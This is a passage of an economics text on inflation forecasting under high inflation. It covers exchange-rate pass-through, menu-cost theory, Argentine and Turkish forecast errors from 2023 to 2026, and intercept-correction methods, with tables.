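A parallel exchange rate causes errors in the opposite direction. Suppose the official rate is 100 pesos to the dollar, the parallel rate is 180, and importers obtain half their dollars at each, for an average cost of 140 pesos. If the government devalues to 180 and the parallel rate does not change, the official price of a dollar rises by 80% but importers' costs rise by only 29%. With a pass-through of 0.3, a forecaster who uses the official rate predicts a 19% rise in prices, while one who uses importers' actual costs predicts 8%. Before the devaluation, the first forecaster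 will have seen prices rise with the parallel rate, which the official rate could not explain.

### Three inflation regimes in Argentina

The longest record of responses at much higher inflation is in Costa and Ruffo's *Regímenes de inflación y dinámica de precios minoristas* (2019), which uses monthly Argentine data from 1957 to 2017. Their model is a VAR of inflation, the exchange rate, wages, the money base and the wholesale price of refined oil products. It has three sets of coefficients, and average inflation over six months determines which set applies. The thresholds, estimated from the data, are 1.91% and 4.30% a month, or about 26% and 68% a year.

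| Average monthly inflation before the shock | Pass-through after 1 month | After 4 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.91% | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 1.91% to 4.30% | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.19 |
| Above 4.30% | 0.19 | 0.73 | 1.05 |

Pass-through can exceed 1 even when firms raise prices by no more than their costs. The simulations start with a surprise depreciation, after which wages, money and the currency itself respond, and the economy can move into a higher inflation regime. If a surprise depreciation of 5% leads to a total depreciation of 10% and prices rise by 6%, pass-through is 1.2 relative to the surprise and 0.6 relative to the total.

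The large difference is between the lowest regime and the other two. The decline from 1.19 to 1.05 is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion, because each equation has 31 coefficients in each regime, and a regime may contain as few as 15% of the months. The highest regime also combines months of 5% inflation with the hyperinflation of 1989–90. Costa and Ruffo simulated depreciations of about 4% and 5% in the two lower regimes and 14.5% in the highest, so the effect of the depreciation's size is hard to separate from the effect of inflation.

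Two other choices by Costa and Ruffo may affect their estimates. From 1993 on, they used the official exchange rate, which was a poor measure of importers' costs in the years when Argentina had a large parallel market. Their main version also assumes that depreciation cannot affect prices in the same month. That is implausible at very high inflation, although they report that changing the assumption made little difference.

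### The cost of changing a price

Why the response speeds up with inflation is easiest to see in a single shop. Economists call the fixed cost of changing a price, such as relabelling goods or working out the new price, a menu cost. Suppose each change costs c, and a price that is off its best level by x percent loses the firm Bx² a month. If the firm changes its price every T months and inflation is π, the gap runs from πT/2 too high to πT/2 too low. The average squared gap is (πT)²/12, so the monthly cost is:

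c/T + B(πT)²/12

Total cost is lowest when the interval between price changes is T = (6c/(Bπ²))^(1/3). The frequency of price changes, 1/T, is therefore proportional to inflation to the power of two-thirds, and the size of each change, πT, is proportional to inflation to the power of one-third. When inflation doubles, prices change 59% more often and each change is 26% larger.

The calculation does not apply at low inflation, because firms change prices mainly for reasons specific to them, such as a new supplier or a poor harvest. Slightly higher inflation turns some price cuts into increases but hardly alters how often prices change. Theory predicts that the elasticity of the frequency of price changes with respect to inflation (the percentage change in frequency for a 1% change in inflation) is zero near price stability and approaches two-thirds at very high inflation.

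Alvarez, Beraja and colleagues, in *From Hyperinflation to Stable Prices* (2019), tested these predictions on 8.6 million prices that Argentina's statistical office collected in Buenos Aires between December 1988 and September 1997, when inflation ranged from almost 200% a month to below zero. The estimated elasticity was indeed close to zero at low inflation, and between one-half and two-thirds at high inflation, depending on how they averaged across goods. A price lasted about 4.5 months at zero inflation and about a week in the hyperinflation of mid-1989.

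| Annual inflation | Typical life of a price, homogeneous goods (months) | Typical life of a price, differentiated goods (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| 10% to 100% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 100% to 500% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Above 500% | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Homogeneous goods include chicken and lettuce, and differentiated goods include shoes and professional services. The difference in how often their prices change narrows as inflation rises, because every firm then has the same overriding reason to change its prices. The figures are least certain at the highest inflation rates, because price collectors visited at most every two weeks and could not tell if a price had changed more than once between visits. But studies of Israel, Poland, Mexico and Norway found similar frequencies of price changes at similar inflation rates.

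These frequencies explain the speed of pass-through better than its eventual size. If prices last 4.5 months on average and each is equally likely to change at any time, only 20% change within a month of a devaluation. If they last a week on average, nearly all do. After a year, however, 93% will have changed even with the 4.5-month average. Costa and Ruffo's one-year estimates still differ by a factor of more than two, so the size of firms' price increases must also matter, and that depends on wages, expectations and further depreciation.

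### A break or a curve

Menu costs also make pass-through depend on the size of the devaluation. After a small devaluation, most firms do better to keep their prices unchanged, but a large one leads many of them to raise prices at once. A linear model fitted to small depreciations will therefore underpredict the effect of a large one, even if firms' pricing rules have not changed.

Suppose 10% of firms change their prices each month, and each 1% rise in the price of the dollar prompts another 1% of firms to do so. Firms that change their prices raise them by the same percentage as the dollar rose. If the dollar rises by d percent, consumer prices rise by d × (0.10 + 0.01d) percent. The table compares this fixed rule with a least-squares line fitted to five months in which the dollar rose by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4%, and with the line refitted after adding a month in which the dollar rose by 40%.

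| Rise in the dollar (%) | Actual rise in prices (%) | First line (%) | Line after adding the large devaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| 40 | 20.0 | 5.6 | 19.9 |

The first regression line, with a slope of 0.14, fits the calm months to within 0.02 points but then misses by 14 points. Re-estimation raises the slope to 0.52, which looks like a structural break. A forecaster who treats it as one will now predict more than double the actual effect of a 10% rise in the exchange rate.

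If the relationship between the exchange rate and prices has changed, the old data are misleading and the forecaster should give them less weight. If the relationship is stable but nonlinear, the old data remain valid, and past devaluations are the most useful part of them. In principle, the forecaster can distinguish the two cases by comparing depreciations of the same size, at similar inflation rates, before and after the suspected break, but a country has few large devaluations, and most of them coincide with a change of policy regime.

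The Bundesbank's estimates show how a stable but nonlinear relationship can look like a structural break. In rolling three-year samples, exchange-rate pass-through within six months rose from about 0.04 just before the inflation of 2021 to about 0.15. A model with one fixed coefficient below 3% inflation and another above it can explain this rise without a break. But for most advanced economies the sample contains only one period of high inflation, so other changes in 2021 could have produced the same pattern. The evidence for a stable relationship is stronger in emerging economies, which have crossed the threshold more often.

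Costa and Ruffo describe their thresholds as structural breaks, but their model is nonlinear and stable, with the same three sets of coefficients in 1960 and 2015. It therefore cannot show whether firms at a given inflation rate respond to the exchange rate differently from how they did decades ago. Findings on such changes are mixed. Jašová, Moessner and Takáts, who stress the need to allow for nonlinearity, found in *Exchange Rate Pass-Through* that pass-through in emerging economies fell after the 2008 financial crisis as inflation declined. Kohlscheen and Mehrotra studied a broader group of 73 emerging and developing economies and found no significant change, with pass-through of 0.20 in the 2010s and 0.17 over four decades.

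### Why exchange rates may add little to a forecast

Adding the exchange rate to a model often does not improve its inflation forecasts, despite the currency's apparent effect on prices. Devereux and Yetman note in *Price-Setting and Exchange Rate* (2010) that a large literature finds at best a weak link between exchange rates and consumer prices. In Duncan and Martínez-García's comparison of 14 emerging economies, models with a real exchange rate rarely beat a simple average of recent inflation.

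Exchange-rate pass-through can be substantial and still do little to improve inflation forecasts, because a forecaster knows only the depreciation that has already happened. In the emerging and developing economies that Kohlscheen and Mehrotra study, a 1% depreciation raises prices by 0.083% in the same quarter, 0.049% in the next and 0.008% four quarters later. If quarterly depreciation has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, knowing the latest figure typically changes the next quarter's forecast by about 0.25 points. If the forecast's other errors are typically 1 point, this reduces the RMSPE by only 3%, and errors in estimating the coefficients can easily cancel that gain. The latest figure barely improves forecasts four quarters ahead.

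The gain should be larger where inflation is high. In Costa and Ruffo's lowest-inflation regime, a typical surprise depreciation adds 0.16 points to the following month's inflation, compared with 2.7 points in the highest. They also found that past depreciation helped to predict Argentine inflation at all five lag lengths they tried, while past growth of the money base helped at only one. But those tests measure fit within the sample, so they do not show that the exchange rate would have improved real forecasts.

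A government that is about to devalue, as Argentina's was in December 2023, needs an estimate of pass-through to forecast inflation conditional on the devaluation, even if the exchange rate adds little to forecasts in calm quarters.

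## Forecasts and outcomes in Argentina and Turkey since 2023

In January 2023 the typical private forecaster in Argentina expected the peso to slide gradually and inflation to stay just below 100%. In December the government more than halved the peso's official value overnight, and by the end of the year prices were more than three times as high as a year earlier. Turkey's central bank also badly underestimated inflation in 2023. Forecasters in both countries have adapted with mixed results in the three years since.

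### Argentina's survey of forecasters

Argentina's central bank, the BCRA, runs a monthly survey of market expectations called the REM. In the last days of each month, about 40 consultancies, research centres and banks submit forecasts, and the BCRA publishes the medians, which are not its own projections.

The REM forecasts below for 2023 and 2025 come from BCRA's *Relevamiento de Expectativas de Mercado Enero 2023* (2023), and the 2024 forecast comes from BCRA's *Market Expectations Survey (REM)* (2024). The 2026 forecast is as reported in Bianchi's *Inflación argentina alcanzaría 20,1% en 2026, economía crecería 3,5%* (2026). Annual rates up to 2024 are the official ones in BCRA's *Objetivos y planes respecto del desarrollo de las políticas monetaria y cambiaria*, and the 2026 rate is the latest REM median, from El Día's *Esperan más inflación con un dólar subiendo*. All rates run from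 December to December, and a positive error means that inflation was higher than forecast.

| Year | Date of REM forecast | REM forecast (%) | Outcome (%) | REM error (points) | Previous year's rate (%) | Error of repeating it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Late January 2023 | 97.6 | 211.4 | +113.8 | 94.8 | +116.6 |
| 2024 | Late December 2023 | 213.0 | 117.8 | −95.2 | 211.4 | −93.6 |
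| 2025 | Late January 2023 | 50.3 | 31.5 | −18.8 | 117.8 | −86.3 |
| 2026 | Late December 2025 | 20.1 | 31.1 (expected) | +11.0 | 31.5 | −0.4 |

For 2023 and 2024, the median forecast was almost the same as the previous year's rate, so repeating that rate would have produced almost the same error. For 2025, repeating the previous year's rate would have produced a much larger error than the median forecast, even though that rate became available almost two years after the forecast. This is because inflation had fallen steeply during 2024 and was below 3% a month by December. For 2026, forecasters expected another large fall, but a forecast of no fall would have been more accurate.

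The 2026 forecast error is closer in size to the earlier ones when measured by the price level than when measured in percentage points, which make it look trivial. Prices were 58% higher than forecast at the end of 2023 and 30% lower at the end of 2024, and they will be about 9% higher at the end of 2026.

### The devaluation of December 2023

At the start of 2023 the BCRA was letting the official exchange rate crawl at about the pace of inflation, and forecasters assumed this would continue. They expected monthly inflation of 5.5% to 6% until July and an exchange rate of 328 pesos per dollar in December. Past accuracy did not help, as the ten participants with the best records had just cut their forecast of inflation for the year by 5.9 points, to 95.2%.

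Inflation exceeded these forecasts well before the December devaluation. By July prices had risen 60% since the previous December, compared with 47% in the monthly forecasts. In August, after a primary election, the government devalued the peso by 18%, and monthly inflation rose above 12%. On 13 December, three days after President Javier Milei took office, the official price of a dollar rose from about 366 pesos to 800. Prices rose 25.5% that month, but they had already risen 148% in the previous eleven months. Measured in logarithms, more than three-fifths of the year's forecast error arose in those eleven months. A median forecast also tends to leave out a jump whose date nobody can predict.

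The new government then changed the rules for the currency and the budget. It set the official exchange rate to depreciate by 2% a month, published a schedule for importers' access to dollars, and issued dollar bonds to deal with importers' debts to foreign suppliers. It also cut energy and transport subsidies, halted most public works and reduced transfers to the provinces. The primary balance, which excludes interest payments, moved from a deficit of nearly 3% of GDP in 2023 to a surplus of 1.8% in 2024. The treasury stopped borrowing from the central bank.

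REM participants knew about these plans when they made their forecasts for 2024, two weeks after the devaluation. They changed their forecast for the primary balance from a deficit of 929 billion pesos to a surplus of 666 billion. In the same survey, however, they raised their inflation forecast by 21 points and expected the dollar to cost 165% more by December 2024, or about 1,700 pesos. At a crawl of 2% a month, a dollar that costs 800 pesos would cost only about 1,015 a year later, so the forecasters did not expect the crawl to last.

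The surplus lasted throughout 2024 and came to about 10.4 trillion pesos, more than 15 times the forecast. Monthly inflation was 20.6% in January, when forecasters had expected 25%, and 4.2% by May. Forecasters had reasonable doubts that the surplus would last, because the Austral Plan and many others had failed in Argentina. But their forecast went wrong because they misjudged whether the government would keep to its policy, which they could not have predicted from coefficients estimated on past data.

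The twelve-month rate kept rising until April 2024, when it peaked at 289.4%, four months after monthly inflation had peaked. The error of a forecast that repeats "last year's rate" therefore depends heavily on the month of the forecast. In late December 2023, the latest published rate was November's 160.9%. A forecast repeating that figure would have missed the 2024 outcome by 43 percentage points, less than half the error of the REM median.

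### Argentina's miss in 2026

The exchange-rate regime changed twice more before the forecasts for 2026. In April 2025 the government replaced the crawl with a band within which the peso floats. The band's limits at first moved by 1% a month, but in December 2025 the BCRA announced that from January they would follow past inflation.

Later that month, forecasters in BCRA's *Relevamiento de Expectativas de Mercado Diciembre de 2025* (2026) expected monthly inflation to fall from 2.0% in January to 1.5% in June. They expected the dollar to average 1,753 pesos in December 2026, 21% more than a year earlier, which meant a 17% fall in the peso. By the end of November 2026, they expected a December average of 1,616 pesos, a fall of only 10%.

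| Change from December 2025 to December 2026 | Forecast in December 2025 | Forecast in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | +20.1% | +31.1% |
| Price of a dollar | +21.0% | +11.5% |
| Consumer prices measured in dollars | −0.7% | +17.5% |

The exchange rate makes the forecast error harder to explain. If pass-through over a year is only 0.2, the stronger peso should have taken about 2 points off inflation. A forecaster who had known the exchange rate in advance would probably have predicted about 18% and missed by 13 points instead of 11.

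The error built up over several months. Prices rose 26.3% in the first ten months of the year, according to Radio Cataratas' *La inflación de octubre fue de 2,2% y acumuló 33,1%* (2026). Its monthly figures imply that inflation averaged 2.6% a month in the first half, compared with about 1.75% implied by the forecasts. For the second half, the forecasts implied 1.3% a month, and the outcome looks likely to be 1.9%. The lowest monthly rate up to October was 1.7%, in August, so inflation never fell to the 1.5% that forecasters had expected for June.

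El Litoral's *Pronóstico de inflación del 1,8% para octubre según el estudio del Central* (2026) attributes the disappointment to dearer beef and to the rise in oil prices after war broke out in the Middle East. The war, which began on 28 February, can be only part of the explanation. BCRA's *Relevamiento de Expectativas de Mercado Enero de 2026* (2026) shows that forecasters had already raised their estimate for January from 2.0% to 2.4% by the end of that month. Regulated prices also contributed. They rose 2.9% in October, mainly because of gas and motor fuel, while core prices rose 1.5%.

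The new rule for the exchange-rate band is another possible explanation for the forecast error. An analyst quoted in El Cronista's *Los bonos CER vuelven a aparecer como los favoritos* argued that the rule removed a nominal anchor, meaning a published path for the currency that holds down expected inflation. He thought this might add 2 to 4 points to inflation forecasts for 2026. The REM median rose by only half a point that month. Adding the full 4 points would still have left the forecast 7 points too low. Since the dollar rose much less than prices, any effect of the rule on inflation would have had to come through expectations.

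A simpler explanation is that forecasters expected disinflation to resume even though the latest data showed no sign of it. Monthly inflation had risen from 1.5% in May 2025 to 2.5% in November. At 2.5% a month, prices rise 34.5% in a year, so a forecast that assumed the November rate would continue would have been 3 points too high. Forecasters had worried about the budget two years earlier, but they no longer did. All of them expected a primary surplus of at least 7.6 trillion pesos in 2026.

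The government was even more optimistic. Its 2026 budget assumed inflation of 10.1%, according to Noticias del 6 (2025), while private forecasts collected by the firm LatinFocus averaged 23.9%.

### Turkey's official forecasts

The best-known inflation forecasts in Turkey are the central bank's, which it publishes four times a year in its Inflation Report. The table uses the forecast from the first report of each year. For 2026, the forecast is the midpoint of the bank's 15% to 21% range, and the outcome is the bank's November 2026 projection, reported in Xinhua's *Türkiye raises 2026 year-end inflation forecast to 29.5 pct* (2026).

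| Year | Date of forecast | Central bank's forecast (%) | Outcome (%) | Bank's error (points) | Previous year's rate (%) | Error of repeating it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | January 2023 | 22.3 | 64.8 | +42.5 | 64.3 | +0.5 |
| 2024 | February 2024 | 36 | 44.4 | +8.4 | 64.8 | −20.4 |
| 2025 | February 2025 | 24 | 30.9 | +6.9 | 44.4 | −13.5 |
| 2026 | February 2026 | 18 | 29.5 (projected) | +11.5 | 30.9 | −1.4 |

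The bank's forecast was too low every year. Using the previous year's rate as the forecast would have been far more accurate in 2023 and 2026, but much less accurate in 2024 and 2025, when inflation was falling quickly.

In Turkey, which method is more accurate overall depends on whether 2023 is included. Over all four years, the RMSPE is 22.7 points for the central bank's forecasts and 12.3 for forecasts that repeat the previous year's inflation rate. Without 2023, it is 9.1 for the central bank and 14.1 for the previous year's rate. In Argentina, the one-year-ahead forecasts for 2023, 2024 and 2026 have an RMSPE of about 86 points by either method, and the 2026 error hardly affects it.

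All these scores also depend on the official index. Nazli (2025), in *Turkey raises end-2025 official inflation forecast range to 25-29%*, advises against drawing any conclusions from official Turkish data. ENAG, an independent group of Turkish academics, estimated 2023 inflation at 127%, almost twice the official rate.

### The policy reversal of June 2023

Using the previous year's inflation rate as a forecast for Turkey gave a nearly perfect result for December 2023, but this was a coincidence. Twelve-month inflation fell from 64.3% in December 2022 to 38.2% in June 2023, then rose to 64.8% in December. A forecast of no change would have been 26 percentage points too high in June.

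From the start of 2023 until June, Turkey's central bank held its interest rate at 8.5% or 9%, far below inflation. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had long argued that high interest rates cause inflation. To support the lira, the authorities sold foreign currency and offered special deposit accounts (KKM), which compensated savers if the lira fell by more than the interest they earned. After winning re-election in May, Erdoğan appointed a new finance minister and a new central bank governor. The bank raised its rate to 15% in June, and by March 2024 the rate had peaked at 50%, according to MNI's *Turkey CenBank Sees Valid Case For March Cut* (2026).

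Turkey's new policy was meant to reduce inflation but initially raised it. The lira lost about a fifth of its value in June, and in July the government increased value-added tax and fuel duty. Prices rose by more than 9% in July and again in August. The central bank raised its forecast for the end of 2023 from 22.3% to 58% in a single report. Argentina's stabilisation, six months later, also began with a rise in inflation. A forecaster who knew only that policy was about to tighten would have correctly predicted the direction of inflation a year later, but not over the first few months.

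Ending the KKM scheme took much longer. The accounts held more than $140 billion in August 2023 and less than $0.1 billion by February 2026, according to the bank's governor, Karahan (2026), in *Recent economic and financial developments in Turkey*. In the same speech he gave five reasons why inflation in 2025 was 6.9 points above the bank's figure of 24%:

- import prices rose with commodity prices
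- drought and frost made food dearer
- weak demand held prices down less than the bank had projected
- prices set by the government rose more than it had assumed
- inflation had more inertia than it had assumed

Only two of these, the weather and world commodity prices, were clearly outside the control of the Turkish authorities.

### The 2026 forecast and the energy shock

The central bank first published a forecast for the end of 2026 in February 2024, and it has raised the figure six times since.

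| Date | Forecast for the end of 2026 (%) |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | 9 |
| Early 2025 | 12 |
| August 2025 | 13–19 |
| February 2026 | 15–21 |
| May 2026 | 26 |
| Third report of 2026 | 28 |
| November 2026 | 29.5 |

If a forecaster uses all available information, each revision is about as likely to be down as up. Six upward revisions in a row would then have a probability of 1 in 64. The actual probability is higher because the last three revisions largely reflect one event, the war that Israel and the United States began against Iran. The war led to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz and a surge in energy prices worldwide (Daily Sabah, *CBRT says won't allow deterioration in medium-term inflation outlook*, 2026).

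Annual energy inflation in Turkey rose by 19 percentage points within two months, to 47%, Karahan (2026) reported in a May speech. If energy makes up a tenth of the basket, that adds about 1.9 points to inflation directly. The central bank raised its forecast by 8 points. The other reasons included higher import and food prices and underlying inflation that was stronger than the bank had projected (ING, 2026). The bank also assumed in May that oil prices would gradually decline during the year, but oil and gas prices rose again in September and October, as did shipping costs.

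But the bank's forecast was already too low before the war. It had doubled by February 2026, when forecasters in a market survey cited by ING expected 23.2%, about 5 points above the middle of the bank's range. They therefore avoided nearly half of the bank's eventual error without knowing about the energy shock.

Karahan said in May that repeated supply shocks since the pandemic had "led to structural breaks". The evidence in his speech better fits a large temporary shock, since inflation in services and core goods was still falling. He also described a change in private school fees that is closer to a structural break. Schools used to raise fees in line with inflation over the past 24 months, but new rules tie the increase to the past 12. Given inflation in 2024 and 2025, a school whose fees followed average inflation would have raised them by about 38% under the old rule and 31% under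 the new one. A model estimated on earlier data would therefore overstate how long past inflation affects school fees.

### Forecasts that double as targets

An official forecast may always be too low because it also serves as a target. Until August 2025 the Turkish central bank used a single figure as both its forecast and its goal. It then began to publish "interim targets" separately, which Gulf Times' *Turkiye central bank says interest rate cuts not on autopilot* (2025) describes as a departure from its previous practice. Karahan called the targets a "commitment and anchor", as Erkoyun and Sezer reported for Reuters. If unions and landlords believe a low figure, they settle for smaller wage and rent increases, which lowers inflation. The central bank therefore has a reason to publish a figure below the one it expects.

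The bank also uses the targets to choose its assumed path for interest rates, according to MNI's *TURKEY*. A projection made this way describes what inflation would be if the bank did whatever was needed to reach the target. When inflation turns out higher, the error alone does not show whether the bank misjudged the economy or kept interest rates too low to meet its own projection.

Separating the target from the forecast helped a little. For the end of 2025, Turkey's central bank had a target of 24% and a new forecast range of 25% to 29%. Inflation was 30.9%, above the range the bank had published less than five months earlier. The forecasts in the last report of 2025 were much better, and inflation ended the year at the lower end of that report's range, as Karahan notes in his *Foreword* to the bank's annual report.

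The bank had promised to change interim targets only in extraordinary circumstances. In February 2026 it kept the target for the year at 16% but raised the forecast range to 15–21%. In May it raised the target to 24% and stopped publishing ranges, saying they could not capture such large and unusual shocks. This also removed one way to check the bank's confidence in its forecasts. The upper limits of both earlier ranges for 2026 were at least 8 percentage points below the rate the bank now projects.

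The longer-term forecasts of Turkey's central bank still match its interim targets. TRT Haber's *Merkez Bankası yıl sonu enflasyon tahminini açıkladı* reports that the bank expects inflation to fall to 21% in 2027, 13.5% in 2028 and 9% in 2029. When it made its forecast in February 2024, the bank planned to reach 9% in 2026.

This explanation does not apply to the errors of REM participants, who have no target to defend. Their errors are also not a direct test of stable-parameter models, because participants can change their methods and assumptions at any time. They still missed the acceleration of 2023, the stabilisation of 2024 and the end of rapid disinflation in 2026, so the freedom to use judgement does not by itself prevent errors when policy or the trend of inflation changes.

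Forecasters again expect inflation to fall sharply in both countries in 2027. The latest REM median for Argentina is 23.2%, up from 21.9% a month earlier, and Turkey's central bank projects 21%. If inflation stayed at the rates now expected for 2026, it would be 31.1% in Argentina and 29.5% in Turkey.

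## Simple forecasts that adapt quickly

Professional forecasters expected inflation in Argentina and Turkey to fall sharply in 2026, but using the previous year's rate as the forecast would have been more accurate. Such a forecast does not rely on an equilibrium mean that can become outdated, but it reacts to every chance movement in prices.

### Four ways to drop or update the mean

The last-value forecast repeats the latest inflation rate for every future period. The four-quarter average forecast repeats the average of the last four quarterly rates, so it takes a year to fully reflect a new level of inflation. Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian made this average a standard benchmark in 2001, when they found that it often beat Phillips curves at forecasting American inflation.

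Differencing keeps a model's estimated persistence but removes its mean. Write the one-lag model for next month and for this month:

π(T+1) = μ + ρ × [π(T) − μ] + ε(T+1)
π(T) = μ + ρ × [π(T−1) − μ] + ε(T)

Subtracting the second line from the first eliminates μ. Leaving out the shocks, the forecast is:

forecast for month T+1 = π(T) + ρ × [π(T) − π(T−1)]

Intercept correction adds the model's latest forecast error to its next forecast without changing the model. If the last forecast was 1.6 points too low, the forecaster raises the next one by 1.6 points.

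Suppose that ρ is 0.6, the model's mean is 2%, and inflation rises to 3.6% after many months at 2%. The table gives each method's forecast, using a four-month average in place of the four-quarter one. The second-to-last row gives expected inflation if the mean has moved to 6%, and the last row gives it if the rise was only a shock.

| | Next month (%) | Three months ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 3.0 | 2.3 |
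| Last value | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Four-month average | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Differenced model | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Intercept correction | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| **Expected inflation, mean now 6%** | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| **Expected inflation, mean still 2%** | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The differenced model is exactly right if the mean has moved. If the mean has not moved, the forecast is 3.1 points too high at three months, an error as large as the uncorrected model's after a real shift. The last value lies between the two, and the average has barely changed.

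One month ahead, differencing and intercept correction give the same forecast. Further ahead, the result depends on how the forecaster applies the correction. Adding 1.6 points once to the finished forecast gives 3.9% at three months, but adding them to the equation at every monthly step gives 5.5%, as differencing does. According to *postshock* (2026), which summarises work by Guillaume Chevillon, how well such corrections perform several periods ahead depends on the horizon, the sample size and the timing of the shift.

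The two simplest forecasts, the last value and the four-period average, are intercept corrections to a model without persistence, which always forecasts μ. Adding the model's latest error gives μ + [π(T) − μ], which is the last value, and adding the average of its last four errors gives the four-period average. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) notes that several ways of protecting a model against shifts reduce it to such a simple forecast, which is often hard to beat.

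Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, gives another reason why simple forecasts succeed. The latest growth rate reflects everything that moves the economy, including variables the forecaster has left out and unnoticed changes in coefficients. A forecaster who uses that rate as the forecast doesn't need to identify any of them.

### What quick adjustment costs

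Suppose that since a break a model has been too low by b on average, and that the rest of each error, ε, is unpredictable with variance σ². Its mean squared error is then b² + σ². Correcting by the latest error removes the bias but brings in an old shock:

[b + ε(t+1)] − [b + ε(t)] = ε(t+1) − ε(t)

The two shocks are independent, so the mean squared error is 2σ². The correction doubles the variance, so it reduces the mean squared error only if b² is greater than σ², that is, if the bias exceeds one standard deviation of the noise. *Intercept corrections and structural change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) established this trade-off between bias and variance for a wider class of models.

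Correcting a forecast by the average of its last k errors adds only σ²/k to the variance, but takes k periods to remove the bias. After j periods, only j of the k errors reflect the break, so a bias of b × (1 − j/k) remains. The table gives the mean squared error, in multiples of σ², for a bias of two standard deviations.

| Errors observed since the break | No correction | Latest error | Average of 4 errors | Average of 12 errors |
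|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.25 | 5.08 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 4.44 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 3.86 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 2.86 |
| 12 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.08 |

No correction helps with a forecast made just before the break. Stevanović tried to address this for the American inflation of 2021 by taking the errors a simple model would have made in the 1970s and adding them to current forecasts. This can work before the first new error is observed, but the forecaster must already suspect that the 1970s are the right comparison.

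A forecaster can also add only a share c of the latest error. The mean squared error is then (1 − c)²b² + (1 + c²)σ², which is lowest at c = b² / (b² + σ²). If the bias equals one standard deviation, the best share is a half, and the mean squared error is 1.5σ², compared with 2σ² for either a full correction or none. In practice, the forecaster doesn't know b and has to guess the share.

If errors have a correlation of r from one period to the next and no lasting bias, a full correction multiplies the mean squared error by 2(1 − r), so it helps only if r is above one half. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) simulates errors that become less persistent halfway through a sample. When the errors of both combined forecasts changed this way, corrections still looked useful over the whole sample but made forecasts less accurate after the change.

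Inflation persistence differed enough between Argentina's regimes to change which forecast would have been more accurate, the last observed value or the current regime's average inflation rate. With the persistence of 0.93 that D'Amato and Garegnani estimated for the 1980s, the last-value forecast would have had an RMSPE 63% lower one month ahead than a forecast that always used the regime's average, assuming that average was known. With the 0.15 they estimated under Convertibility, its RMSPE would have been 30% higher.

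In a test on British money demand data, Hendry compared forecasts of quarterly growth in real money holdings over the five years after the 1984 change in the law.

| Forecast | Average error (points) | RMSPE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores interest on accounts | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| The same model, differenced | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Model that includes interest on accounts | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| The same model, differenced | 0.1 | 1.8 |
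| Last quarter's growth | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Average growth over four quarters | −0.1 | 1.8 |

Differencing cut the wrong model's RMSPE by nearly two-thirds but raised the right model's by more than half. A forecaster who could not tell which model was right would have had good reason to difference. But the comparison overstates the accuracy of both models, because their "forecasts" used each quarter's actual interest rates and inflation.

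Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, compare such methods to insurance, because they make forecasts less accurate when no break occurs. They also warn that forecasters have often failed badly despite using intercept corrections, and that an error in the latest data affects a forecast like a location shift. Castle and Clements, in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, derive the biases that result from faulty data, one-off jumps and real shifts. In a high-inflation country, a postponed tariff increase or a devaluation can distort the latest month's data in this way.

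### A comparison in fourteen emerging economies

Duncan and Martínez-García (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2019) ran the largest test of the four-quarter average outside the rich countries. It covers Chile, China, Colombia, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines, South Africa, Thailand and Turkey. The first estimates used data for 1980–2000, and the test forecasts cover 2000–16.

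The average was compared with nine other models. Three were autoregressions. Two of these had two lags and differed in how they forecast more than one quarter ahead, and the third had four lags. A fourth model added an international factor, a single series that summarises inflation in 32 countries. The others were a Phillips curve, three Bayesian VARs and a model whose coefficients drift over time.

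The table gives the RMSPE of the four-quarter average divided by that of each rival, so a figure below 1 means the average was more accurate. Each figure is the median across the 14 countries. In the "corrected" columns, only the rivals have intercept corrections.

| Rival model | 1 quarter | 1 quarter, corrected | 12 quarters | 12 quarters, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, two lags, iterated | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 1.05 |
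| Autoregression, two lags, direct | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.05 |
| Autoregression, four lags | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Autoregression with international factor | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Phillips curve | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| VAR: inflation, international factor | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| VAR: inflation, production, exchange rate, commodities | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| VAR: inflation, commodities | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
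| Time-varying coefficients | 1.07 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| **Average of the nine** | **0.95** | **0.85** | **0.75** | **0.85** |

The average had only a small lead in forecasts one quarter ahead. In a joint test across countries against three of the strongest rivals, it was more accurate at 4, 8 and 12 quarters but not at one. This fits the error formula for location shifts, in which an outdated mean adds more error as the horizon grows.

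Intercept corrections made every rival less accurate one quarter ahead, because the variance they added outweighed any reduction in bias. At 12 quarters, they made the autoregressions much more accurate, and slightly better than the average. They also improved the Phillips curve forecasts. The other five models got worse, probably because they already followed recent inflation fairly closely, so the correction mostly added noise.

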